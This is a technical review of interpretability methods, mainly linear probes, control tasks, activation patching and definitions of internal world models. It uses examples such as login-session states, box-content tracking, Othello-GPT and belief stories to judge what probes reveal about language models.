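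The experimenter generated about 4,000 sessions containing tool calls, results and irrelevant text. The model read them without acting, and a linear probe predicted the state from the model's activation at each event.

| Source of the prediction | All events, per cent correct | Events where only order decides, per cent correct |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's activations | 88.6 | 80.8 |
| Best possible method that ignores order | not reported | 60.4 |
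| Words in the transcript and their counts | 76.9 | 53 |
| Always guessing the commonest state | 20 | not reported |

### Baselines without the model

The probe scored 88.6 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing, but a classifier given only the transcript's text reached 76.9 per cent. Most of the probe's score therefore doesn't require the model to track the objects' states. Researchers can use a text-only baseline to avoid crediting a model with information that can be inferred from the wording.

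A harder test is whether the probe can beat every method that ignores the order of events. Order matters because a login followed by a logout leaves the session logged out, while the reverse leaves it logged in. Suppose the same collection of events ends in one state in six sessions and in another state in four. A method that ignores order must give the same answer for all ten, so it can get at most six right. Choosing the most common final state for every collection gets 60.4 per cent right, which is the limit for such methods. The probe gets 80.8 per cent right, which shows that the activations contain information about order.

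The model's activations may still contain less than a running record of the session. The probe identified "logged in" and "zero failures" about 96 per cent of the time, but the most recent successful login or logout is usually enough to recognise either. A text-only classifier that found this event would also exceed the accuracy limit for classifiers that ignore event order. The experiment doesn't report such a baseline, so its conclusion that the model follows the events as they unfold is somewhat too strong.

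### Untrained models and meaningless labels

A probe can also succeed by learning the task on its own from input text that the activations preserve. The experimenter therefore repeated the procedure on a model with random weights. Accuracy was much lower and fell with depth, so the original model's training must have contributed something to its result.

Training a probe on random labels shows how much it can memorise. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced this control for probes that predict grammatical labels such as noun and verb. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Since grammar can't predict these labels, a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. They call the difference between accuracy on the real labels and accuracy on the random ones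 selectivity.

A linear probe trained on activations from ELMo, an older language model, got 97.2 per cent of the real labels right and 71.2 per cent of the random ones. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. Because the nonlinear probe also learned most of the random labels, its slightly higher accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence that it found more grammar. Barez and colleagues explain that when selectivity, the gap between the two scores, is low, we can't tell whether a probe used the intended property or spurious features.

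Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Hewitt and Liang found that probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4 points). Similarly, accuracy in the login experiment was highest at layer 4, but probes on early layers also learned random labels well when those labels depended only on how the transcript was phrased. The author therefore used layer 18 for the later tests.

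This control also has limits. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table can solve the control task by returning a word's training label, or the most common label if the word is new. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially on a model with random weights, even though the labels were just as arbitrary. The control score therefore also depends on how easily individual words can be identified from the activations. A low control score at layer 18 makes memorised phrasing a less likely explanation of the login results, but it doesn't measure how much information about the state the activations contain.

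### Keeping related examples together

Activations from one session resemble one another because they share most of their text. If a probe were trained on some of them and tested on others, it could get answers right by recognising the session. The login experiment avoided this by putting all activations from a session in either the training set or the test set. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took the same precaution with activations from a model's written reasoning, keeping all activations from one question in the same set.

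Different sessions can also share a template. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, studied arithmetic problems in which an earlier step sometimes contained a planted error. They checked for leakage by keeping all versions of a problem together in either the training set or the test set. The probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random corrupted example above a random clean one, changed by at most 0.003. They also trained probes on four types of error and tested them on a fifth, and the AUROC stayed above 0.91. This is a stronger test, because the probe can't have memorised the signs of an error type it wasn't trained on.

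Repeating the login experiments with differently worded transcripts that also stated the rules at the beginning gave similar results, so it is less likely that the results depend on one set of phrases. Training a probe on one wording and testing it on the other would have been more informative.

### Two failures or a locked account

The probe had the most difficulty distinguishing "two failures" from "locked". The total number of failures is only sometimes enough to tell them apart. For example, a session might contain three failed logins, one successful login and one logout. The account is locked if all three failures come after the logout, but its state is "two failures" if one comes before the successful login and two come after the logout.

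Among events where order determines the state and the true state is one of these two, the probe was right 50.8 per cent of the time, about as often as a coin toss would be. No layer gave meaningfully better accuracy. Stating the rules at the start raised accuracy only to 56 per cent. The author concluded that the model does not store the count.

The errors also changed with the amount of irrelevant text. Immediately after a failed attempt, the probe recognised "two failures" 82 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 34 per cent after two to four turns of irrelevant text and 10 per cent after five to eight, mostly because it returned "locked" instead. For sessions that were locked, accuracy rose from 59 per cent to as much as 96 per cent as irrelevant text accumulated.

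According to the author, the model becomes more certain that the account is locked. But this increase appears in the probe's outputs, and the probe's training data may explain it. A session with two failures leaves that state at the next login attempt, while a locked session can continue indefinitely with permitted reads. Long stretches of filler without a login attempt may therefore be more common in locked sessions, and a probe could learn them as a cue. Training the probe on sessions with the same distribution of filler for both states would test this. If the increase disappeared, there would be no reason to attribute it to the model.

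### Two probes trained on separate halves

To find out whether the errors came from the model or the probe, the author divided the training sessions in half and trained a new probe on each half. If the model had stored a definite but wrong count, both probes should detect it and make the same mistake. If it had stored no definite count, each probe's mistakes would depend on chance features of its own training data. On events where the original probe had confused the two states, the new probes agreed in 33.8 per cent of cases. Agreement never exceeded 62.3 per cent for any of the 29 kinds of confusion between states, so the author attributed the errors to the probe.

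The 33.8 per cent agreement is strangely low, since two independent fair coin tosses agree half the time. Agreement could be lower if the new probes often chose among three or more states, or if the author counted only cases in which both repeated the original mistake. Coin tosses would give 25 per cent under that second way of counting. It is unclear from the published account whether either explanation applies, so the number has no clear baseline. Running the same test on the original probe's correct answers, and on probes trained with shuffled labels, would provide a baseline.

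The drift toward "locked" is also hard to explain as random error. After long stretches of filler, the original probe made the same mistake nine times out of ten, so probes trained on either half should have learned the same cue and usually agreed. Perhaps most of the errors in the test came from events with little filler, but the author doesn't report agreement by amount of filler.

Selecting only errors also lowers agreement. When a probe is right 96 per cent of the time, many of its mistakes will lie near a boundary, where a small change in the weights changes the answer. Each new probe is also less reliable because it is trained on only half the data. Probes can therefore disagree on these examples even when the signal is clear elsewhere.

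### Why a wrong reading can be confident

The original probe assigned probabilities of 79 to 93 per cent to its wrong answers. Softmax produces such numbers whenever one score is far enough above the others, whatever caused the difference. For example, a probe might learn to raise the score for "locked" by 4 for every unit of a coordinate that only reflects the formatting of the last reply. If the coordinate is 0.5, "locked" leads "two failures" by 2 and gets a probability of 88 per cent. A probe trained on the other half of the data might have learned a weight of −4, and would then give "two failures" 88 per cent.

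A probe can easily learn large weights on irrelevant coordinates when activations have many coordinates and training examples are limited. A high probability then shows that the activation lies far from the probe's boundary, but not that the boundary corresponds to a state the model represents.

### What disagreement can't rule out

Even with a better baseline, low agreement would only show that the two probes found no stable linear signal for these errors. The state might depend on the product of two signals, as disc colour does in Othello-GPT, where linear probes for it failed. Two linear probes trained on limited data for such a state would learn small accidental weights and often disagree.

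A nonlinear probe could test for such a code, though it would need controls for memorisation. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) compared linear and nonlinear probes in a study of how language models fail on medical tasks. The nonlinear probes were no better at classifying failures, and one was only slightly better at predicting whether an answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.734 against 0.720, so the linear probe probably missed little in that study. No such comparison is reported for the login experiment.

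The count could also be readable at a different token or under different labels. Or the model might count only when a question requires it, by looking back at the earlier attempts, much as the box models seem to look back at removals. The login experiment doesn't test this, because the model never had to decide whether another attempt was allowed.

The test is at least sensible in comparing the probes' answers rather than their weights. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of networks that solve puzzles, found that when probes were trained for the same target with different random seeds, their directions agreed only to about 0.71. Several other probes reached 77.8 to 84.9 per cent accuracy with unstable directions. Probes with different weights can therefore read the same information, especially when several coordinates carry it.

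### Agreement on "unknown"

For a three-way probe, the test can also fail in the opposite direction. Suppose the activation contains no information about a key's location, so the scores for "in" and "out" are near zero, while the score for "unknown" comes only from a bias of 2. The probe then gives "unknown" a probability of about 79 per cent. If each class is equally common in both halves, two new probes will learn similar biases and agree almost every time, although neither has found a signal for missing information. Class weights, like those in the box study, can change this bias, but the probe may still default to "unknown".

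Agreement between two probes also doesn't show what they have detected. Both could respond to invented names, or to the absence of any sentence about a drawer. A better test would pair texts with nearly the same words, only one of which includes enough information to locate the key. The researcher should then check whether both probes' "unknown" scores on the other text exceed what the bias alone gives. If the probes agree only because neither "in" nor "out" scores highly, the result is evidence of a missing location signal, not of a separate representation of "unknown".

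### Asking the model as well

Researchers can also compare a probe's reading with the model's answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES every time, so it was right half the time. A linear probe, tested on logical structures absent from its training data, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

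Most of the knowledge that the model seems not to express was already in its output. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the score for NO from the score for YES. If this margin is, for example, usually 5 for valid conclusions and 3 for invalid ones, the model answers YES to both, but a threshold of 4 would separate them. They fitted one threshold on other logical structures, and accuracy rose from 50 to 81 per cent.

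| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the YES–NO margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model in free answers partly because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. For both models, the probe did only slightly better than the margin. Some of the signal also came from how plausible a conclusion sounded. With the premises removed, a probe on the smallest model still reached 0.817.

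The comparison separates three explanations for a model that answers at chance. If the margin ranks examples well, the answer threshold is wrong. If only the probe does well, the information is present but doesn't properly affect the answer. If both do badly, the test has found no recoverable information, at least linearly. Villuri and colleagues got the third result when Qwen3-0.6B had to follow four to six moves on a grid, where the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581.

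An answer threshold doesn't explain every gap between a probe's accuracy and the model's. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models on questions whose evidence contradicts common sense, such as one about a fictional world where smoking prevents lung cancer. Probes were right at least 96.9 per cent of the time, but yes/no answers were right only 35.0 to 52.5 per cent of the time, and recalibrating them barely helped. Qwen2.5-7B scored 26.3 per cent on the ordinary question but 98.8 per cent when it had to choose between two causal arrows labelled A and B, so it could evidently give the right answer in another format. However, a probe trained on one phrasing averaged only 67.2 per cent on others, so the probes were less general than their scores suggest.

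A good probe also may not predict the model's mistakes. Goel and colleagues' probes detected planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants, but their AUROC was only 0.47 to 0.53 for predicting whether the error would make the final answer wrong. The models solved 23 to 31 per cent of the clean problems, so there were few cases where a planted error could turn a right answer into a wrong one. The scores for predicting wrong answers are therefore imprecise, although they show no sign of a strong relationship.

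For the login sessions, a researcher could end each transcript with "Is the account locked?" and compare the YES–NO margin after two failures with the margin for a locked account. If the margins differed where the linear probe could not separate the two states, the model would have the information to count failures, and the probe would have failed to detect it or been applied in the wrong place. Equal margins would strengthen the case that the model doesn't count failures, but only for this way of asking.

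### Changing the state of a session

The login experiment was meant to test whether the model would break the rules when given a task that required writing, but this test was never run. The study also made no interventions, so even where the probe was accurate, the results don't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. The best states for a first intervention would be "logged in" and "zero failures". After a push from "logged in" toward "zero failures", the model should become less likely to write and more likely to log in, but it should still read.

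Patching would be more useful for the missing count. A researcher could copy an activation from a locked session into a session with two failures, using transcripts with the same events in different orders. If the model then stopped trying to log in, the activation must have carried relevant information, even if no linear probe could detect it. The test works only if the model normally behaves differently in the two states, because otherwise the patch has no difference to transfer.

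In Ding and Zhang's experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, changing the activation's component along their causal direction hardly affected the yes/no answers, but replacing the whole activation with one from a matched common-sense question corrected 57 per cent of 42 wrong answers. They made this replacement at layer 27 of 28, where the activation may already contain the other question's answer, which could explain the difference. A patch in the login experiment should therefore be made at an earlier layer, before the model has chosen its next action.

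Mehrafarin and Konstas also found that one shared direction can fail where individual ones succeed. For each question, they patched in activations and built a direction by comparing those that led to the correct answer with those that did not. Turning the final prompt activation toward this direction raised Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy from 46 to 85 per cent. Averaging the directions within each task removed the gain. They used the correct answers to choose the activations, so the 85 per cent doesn't show that the model could find these directions itself. But the failure of the averaged directions does mean that if one common push toward "locked" had no effect, the count could still be present in a form that differs from session to session.

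## Whether the results show an internal world model

Researchers disagree about what a world model is, so the same experiment can count as evidence for or against one. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from the rewards its actions bring, a world model usually has to predict what an action will do. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require only that it represent the present state of a situation, which researchers can test for with probes and interventions. All three also worked on the original Othello study.

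### A definition built on probes

The definition starts with a world w, for example a hall with a drawer and a key. A writer turns it into a text, α(w). The lower layers of a network turn the text into activations, f(α(w)), and the upper layers turn these into an output. The activations contain a world model if some simple function g satisfies

g(f(α(w))) = φ(w)

where φ(w) is a simplified description of the world, such as where the key is. Someone who reads the activations with g then gets the same description as someone who looks into the hall. If g is linear, it is a linear probe. The equation only has to hold approximately, and if it does, the world model may explain only part of the network's behaviour.

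The label "unknown" is hard to fit into this equation. The key in the hall is either in the drawer or somewhere else. "Unknown" describes what the text has revealed, so two texts about the same hall can need different labels. The equation can work for this label only if the "world" includes what the writer chose to mention. A probe for "unknown" therefore tests whether the model represents what a reader could know, rather than a fact about the situation itself, such as whether an Othello square is empty.

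Several further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. Facts such as which capital belongs to which country can fail this condition, because simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of them. Finding such facts in a network's activations therefore doesn't show that the network worked them out. A world model is *emergent* if no simple function could read it from the output either. If a network's task is to judge whether a review is positive, for example, its activations will almost inevitably contain the reviewer's opinion.

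To count as *causal*, the world model must also affect some aspect of the output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg illustrate this with an earlier network that wrote product reviews one character at a time. The value of a single neuron tracked the reviewer's opinion. Holding it at zero made the network write negative text, and holding it at one made it write positive text. The neuron controlled only this aspect of the output and didn't determine which character came next. A stricter version of the condition requires the world model to determine the output completely, but the three researchers doubt that anyone will find such a model in ChatGPT.

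Finally, a world model can be *local*, meaning it works only for some kinds of input. Their example is the 2021 text-game study, whose models had received extra training on one narrow domain. They suspect that local world models are the most researchers can hope for in general-purpose systems.

None of these conditions is about accuracy on a task. A program could predict every tic-tac-toe position correctly from a lookup table of move sequences, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would not say that it has a model of the game. In work by Vafa and colleagues, cited by Drożdż and Heilbron, networks trained on routes through a city made nearly perfect predictions even though their internal maps were spatially incoherent.

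### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks the narrower question of when a pattern of activations represents a property, such as a word's part of speech. She proposes three conditions. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property, at least in principle. She regards these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

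The misrepresentation condition is meant to explain mistakes. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation is that it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If so, the activations should encode the word as a verb, and correcting them should make BERT classify the sentence as grammatical.

Steering in Othello deliberately creates a misrepresentation. The edited activations describe a different board from the one the moves produce, and the model predicts legal moves for the edited board. A misrepresentation that arises without such editing would be more informative, and the box experiments may contain one. When a text removes a pill from one box, the models often leave out a second pill in another box, and erasing the removal signal usually makes them include it again. Whether this is misrepresentation depends on what the signal means. If it means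 "the pill is gone everywhere", it is false. If it means "this sentence removes a pill", it is true, but the model later applies it to the wrong box. The intervention gives the same result under both interpretations.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops this condition. It argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains behaviour on its own, so a test for representation needn't include the possibility of error. It also criticises Harding for tying representation to a particular task, because this makes claims about representation less general. The box results give some reason to keep representation tied to a task. At the box number, the model uses the signal for an added object but apparently not the one for a removed object, although a single probe reads both.

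In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) sets a higher standard for what he calls systematic understanding. A system needs an internal model that captures real regularities more compactly than a list of cases would and that supports reliable predictions. He thinks deep learning systems often meet this standard, but that their understanding is fragmented, working locally without combining into general principles. He sets language models aside because he would first have to ask whether they understand language, and then whether this gives them an understanding of the world. Fragmented understanding still describes the box results well, since the model handles an ordinary removal but fails when the same object is in two boxes.

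### Comparing the cases

The table lists the cases together with the belief stories of Prakash and colleagues, who used patching instead of probes.

| Case | Third class, or classes | Place of the signal | Change to the activations | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text games | Unknown: the transcript leaves the fact open | Mentions of the object, or a beaker's entry in the opening description | Vectors from a second text, for drained beakers only | More instructions treated both beakers as empty; nobody tested "unknown" |
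| Othello | Empty: no disc on the square | Latest move, most layers | Push along the probe's directions in every layer | Predictions nearly always matched the edited board |
| Boxes, object token | Does not exist: absent or not mentioned in the phrase | Object in the phrase, early layers | Null-space projection in one layer | The removed object returned |
| Boxes, box number | Same as above | Box number in the phrase, early layers | Projection in one or many layers, and pushes | No change for removals; added objects disappeared |
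| Statements | Neither: the statement uses invented names | Tokens that the training method selects | Push along the "true" direction only | The correct ending's probability changed; nobody tested "neither" |
| Spatial relations | Six relations and no "unknown" | Last token before the full stop | Vector added at the prompt's final token | The model named the chosen relation in 74.3 per cent of cases |
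| Login sessions | Six states and no "unknown" | Each event in the session | None | Not tested |
| Belief stories | Unknown: the character couldn't see the action | Sentence about visibility and the question, without a probe | Vectors from a second story | "Unknown" changed to the name of a drink |

The Othello model best meets the conditions for a world model. A linear probe can't recover a disc's owner from a simple list of moves, and a list of legal replies probably doesn't reveal most owners either, so the model's representation of the board is learned and emergent. The steering results show that it is also causal. The model uses simpler rules late in the game, but the definition allows this.

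Each of the other cases provides only part of the evidence for an internal world model. In the boxes task, the signal at "jar" is causal but hardly learned, because the word "Remove" comes just before it and a simple classifier could read the label from the text. The steered spatial relation is the answer itself, so it isn't emergent. The login states are at least partly learned, since the probe did better than any method that ignores the order of events, but nobody has tested whether they are causal.

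No experiment has met all the conditions for a label that means "the text doesn't say". The experiments with belief stories come closest, because patching changed the model's answer, but the patched vectors may contain much more than a signal for missing knowledge.

### Seven boxes or only one

A model that kept a record of the whole situation would represent the contents of every box when it reached the question, while one that worked only on demand would represent just the contents of the box named in the question. Tang and colleagues compared these possibilities with probes at the last token, the word "the" in "Box 1 contains the".

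They trained one whole-state probe for each of the 100 objects, with eight classes, one for each of the seven boxes and one for "not present". They also trained 100 two-way probes to classify whether an object was in the queried box, and another 100 to classify whether the text mentioned the object. In the example where Box 1 ends up with the peach, the watch and the apple, the whole-state probes should also place the clock in Box 2 and the book in Box 5. The queried-box probes should output "yes" for the peach, the watch and the apple and "no" for everything else.

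Since most of the 100 objects never occur in a given text, Tang and colleagues also calculated accuracy for mentioned objects only. In CodeLlama-13B, the whole-state probes stayed below 0.3 in every layer, where chance is about 0.12. The queried-box probes reached nearly 0.9, with chance at 0.5. The probes for mentioned objects were also highly accurate, so the last token contains information about which objects occur in the text, but apparently not which box each one is in. Llama-3.1-70B showed a similar pattern.

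The queried-box result is weaker than it looks because the realistic baseline is often well above 0.5. The example text mentions nine objects. If the question were about Box 2, which holds only the clock, a probe that always answered "no" would be right for eight of the nine objects, or 89 per cent. For Box 1, it would be right for six.

Recall and precision are more informative. The queried-box probes identified 63 per cent of the objects in the box, and 57 per cent of the objects they assigned to it were actually there. Choosing mentioned objects at random would have given a precision of about 11 per cent for the box with the clock and 33 per cent for the box with three objects. The probes clearly detect something about the queried box, but they often get its contents wrong.

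The whole-state probes' small advantage over chance may come entirely from the queried box. Suppose the last token encodes the number and contents of that box and nothing about the others. If mentioned objects are spread evenly over the seven boxes, a probe could place one in seven correctly and would have to guess the rest, which gives

1/7 + 6/7 × 1/8 = 0.25

This is close to what Tang and colleagues found, so there is little sign at this token that the model also tracks the other six boxes.

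Another limitation is that the queried-box signal was strongest near the final layers, where the model is about to name an object from that box. The probes may be reading the answer as it forms rather than detecting an emergent world model. They show that the model has the answer by then, but not that it used a description of the box to get it.

### Earlier states across the layers

The model could still work through the changes one at a time after reading the question. For Box 1, it would first represent the peach alone, then the peach and the watch, and finally all three objects. The first of these states would be in an early layer and the last in a later layer.

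Tang and colleagues trained separate probes at the last token for the final contents of the queried box and for its contents before each operation on it. If the model worked step by step, the probes for earlier states should do best in earlier layers, but those states were readable in about the same layers as the final one, usually with lower accuracy. Part of the accuracy on earlier states is unavoidable, since the peach is in the box in all three states and a probe for the final contents would get it right in each.

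Tang and colleagues conclude from these results that the model collects the relevant information from the whole text in parallel, once the question identifies a box. They suggest that the wording encourages this. Every operation names the objects it affects, so the model can process an instruction without tracking what each box contains. They also cite a 2024 study by Li, Cao and Cheung, *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, which found that models tend to compute only the variables that matter for the goal. In the box task, the goal doesn't involve any particular box until the question arrives.

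### A record without a running total

A probe at the last token can miss information that the model stores at earlier tokens. Later layers can attend to any earlier token, so the model doesn't need to copy everything to the last one. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define the state of the network as the activations of all tokens at a given layer. Their definition predates the box study, but the point applies to it.

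Such a record would list each change to a box without giving the resulting contents. The phrase about the peach would contain one entry for Box 1, and the phrases about the watch and the apple would contain two more. The three-way probes detected such entries, because they could decode from the box number whether the phrase added or removed an object.

In principle, a linear function could even calculate the balance by adding one for each phrase that puts the jar in Box 2 and subtracting one for each phrase that takes it out. If the jar starts in Box 2, leaves and returns, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so it is in Box 2. This works for every object and box because the task allows only valid operations. Tang and colleagues didn't train a probe that adds signals across phrases, and small errors in each phrase's signal might make the sum unreliable. But if such a probe worked, the activations would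 contain a description of all seven boxes under the 2025 definition. That description might also count as learned, because each entry combines a verb, an object and a box number that occur at different tokens.

That description would still fail the causal test for removals, because erasing the entry at the box number doesn't return a removed object to the model's answer. The model would contain a fairly good record but rely on a cruder signal at the object token.

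Tang and colleagues tested whether the operation phrases encode a box's current contents after each operation. They trained probes on the activations at the box number in each phrase. In the example, the probe should output the peach and the watch at the phrase that puts the watch into Box 1, and all three objects at the later phrase that moves the apple there. The table compares these probes with the ones in the question.

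| Model and token | Accuracy on mentioned objects, per cent | Recall, per cent | Precision, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, box number in an operation | 88 | 29 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, box number in an operation | 85 | 51 | 15 |
| CodeLlama-13B, box number in the question | 77 | 36 | 9 |
| CodeLlama-13B, "the" at the end of the question | 89 | 63 | 57 |

Precision is very low everywhere except at the last token, so the box numbers don't seem to encode the current contents. The large difference between the last two rows also suggests that the model gathers the objects only after processing the box number in the question.

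However, Tang and colleagues trained the probes within the operation phrases only on the last layer, because the probes at the end of the question worked best near the final layers. The last layer's activation is mainly used to predict the next token, which after a box number is usually a full stop. The remove tag was clearest around layers 5 to 10, and a running balance might also appear there and fade later. Repeating the test in every layer would show whether it does, at least for linear signals.

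### Exact tracking without step-by-step simulation

A model can track a situation exactly without computing most of its intermediate states. Li, Guo and Andreas showed this with permutations, instructions that rearrange a row of three or five objects. They trained small language models on sequences of 100 instructions and required the correct order after every one. This is harder than the box task in one respect, because an instruction such as "swap the first two" moves different objects depending on their current order.

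The models' activations fitted a method that combines neighbouring instructions first, rather than the more obvious method of applying them one after another. For four rearrangements a, b, c and d, it computes ab and cd separately and then combines the results. Each layer doubles the length of the combined stretch, so seven layers can cover 128 instructions. Until the last step, the model stores how a stretch of instructions would rearrange any row, not how the objects are arranged at some point in the sequence.

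Some of the models used a variant that begins with a shortcut. Any rearrangement takes either an even or an odd number of two-object swaps, and the model can compute which by counting the instructions that take an odd number. This rules out half of the possible orders, and the model then combines instructions to determine which of the remaining orders is correct. These models generally did worse on long sequences than those that used the plain method.

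Patching and probing both supported these descriptions, although Li, Guo and Andreas caution that each method must produce the patterns they looked for, but finding those patterns doesn't prove that the model uses the method. Likewise, if the box probes show that earlier states don't appear in earlier layers, the model isn't simulating each step, but it may still use a correct method that never produces those states.

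The experiment can't show how an ordinary language model processes a story. Its models had to output the current order after every instruction, so they had to compute it. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether language models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary text.

### Stored addresses in belief stories

Prakash and colleagues explain in more detail how a model could store information for questions it hasn't seen yet. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. According to their account, the model marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and the cup next to the mark for the second drink. When the question asks about Carla and the cup, the model forms matching marks at the end of the prompt and uses attention to find where the original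 marks were stored. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback.

To look up the answer, the model first retrieves the mark "second drink" and then uses it to retrieve the word "coffee". To test this, the researchers wrote a second story with the characters and objects in reverse order and with different drinks, so that the right answer was its first drink, tea. They then copied the activation at the last token of this story into the model's run on the original story.

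When the copied activations came from beyond layer 56, Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they came from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer". "Beer" is not the correct answer for either story, but it is the first drink in the original story. The copied activation must therefore have carried the instruction to fetch the first drink rather than the word itself. This is unusually good evidence for a particular mechanism, because general damage or a preference for one word would be unlikely to produce that answer.

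The mechanism may also explain some "unknown" answers. Another test asked about a character who never appeared in the story, so the correct answer was "unknown". Patching in activations from a story that did include the character could change the answer to a drink. The model may therefore have no signal for "unknown" before it reads the question. It may give this answer when the lookup finds no match, in which case a three-way probe trained on the story's tokens would have no "unknown" signal to detect.

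Whether lookbacks amount to a world model depends on how one interprets the marks. They connect the right character with the right drink, as a model of the story should. But "first drink" describes the order in which the text mentions the drinks, which could be reversed without changing the story. The stories also never change a container's contents after a character fills it, so they don't show how the language model would update its record of those contents.

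Propositional probes, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt's 2024 method for reading facts from the activations, provide further evidence for a record spread over the text. The readings stayed accurate when the model's answer was unfaithful to the text. The probes therefore detected more than the answer the model was about to give, which supports the claim that such a record is emergent. But if the record is right and the answer is wrong, the model didn't use the record properly. By Harding's conditions, the mistake doesn't come from misrepresentation. Like the belief stories, these tests involved facts that stay the same throughout the text.

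### What correct answers leave open

Accuracy on stories can't show whether a model has a world model or a good method of retrieval. Drożdż and Heilbron, who found human-level tracking in a model with 410 million parameters, also tested models on stories with invented words such as "gallel" and with unlikely objects such as a volcano in a drawer. Accuracy stayed within three percentage points of accuracy on ordinary stories, so the models can't have relied on knowing where objects are usually kept.

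Added complexity also affected people more than large models. Human accuracy on open questions fell from 87.2 per cent for one object in one place to 65.0 per cent for three objects with interleaved moves. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about 70 billion parameters each, stayed close to 100 per cent. If the large models tracked a situation as people do, one might expect at least a slight decline, whereas looking up a single object in the text would not get much harder as other objects were added. But a large model may simply have enough capacity to track four objects.

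A simple retrieval rule is enough to answer all the example questions that Drożdż and Heilbron print. The rule is to find the last sentence that moves the object and name the place it goes to. In one story, Lila puts a bookmark into a bag and then moves it to the drawer, so the rule gives "drawer". The rule doesn't require knowing where any other object is or where the bookmark was before.

The multiple-choice version may offer a further cue, because the two continuations whose probabilities it compares differ in more than the object's current location. In one example, the correct continuation moves a wallet from the box to the bag, while the wrong one moves it from the bag to a basket that the story never mentions. A model that assigns higher probability to places already mentioned would favour the correct continuation even if it didn't track the wallet. In some of the more complex examples,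 the wrong continuation similarly has the character pick the object up from a place the story never mentions. In another, the story has already mentioned every place, so this cue is absent. Drożdż and Heilbron note that their tests can't identify the method the models use.

### A partial world model or retrieval shortcuts

The language models may have a partial world model, which stores relations as the text introduces them and assembles the part a question needs, or a collection of retrieval shortcuts, which find words connected with the question and raise or lower those words' scores. In either case, probes should be able to read the state of the queried box at the end but not the states of the other boxes, so the whole-state probes can't distinguish between the two explanations.

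Shortcuts explain the removal errors better than a world model does. In any reasonable model of the situation, taking a pill from Box 0 leaves the pill in Box 3 where it is. A rule that lowers the score of every recently removed word would produce the mistake that Tang and colleagues found, and it would still work in ordinary box texts. Such a rule would also explain why a more accurate signal at the box number has no effect on removals.

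A partial world model explains the belief-story results better than a shortcut does. A shortcut that promoted words near "Carla" would not be expected to produce "beer" after the patch. The language model must have stored a relation in a form that it could apply to a different story. Llama-3.1-70B's success with returned objects also counts against the crudest shortcut, which would suppress every word that has followed "Remove".

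The Othello-GPT results aren't disputed in the same way, because the model represents the whole board, which its training encourages. In the box texts, by contrast, an instruction makes sense even without knowing what the boxes contain, and most of the contents never affect the answer.

This difference suggests a test using an instruction that names no objects, such as "Put everything from Box 2 into Box 5." The model would have no object token on which to place a remove tag, so to answer a question about Box 5, it would have to work out what Box 2 held at that moment. A model with only shortcuts that depend on named objects should usually fail, while one that can build a partial world model should often succeed. In the second case, a probe might find the contents of Box 2 at that instruction or, if the model works them out only when asked, at the end of the question. Patching in the activations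 from a text where Box 2 held something else should then change the answer for Box 5.
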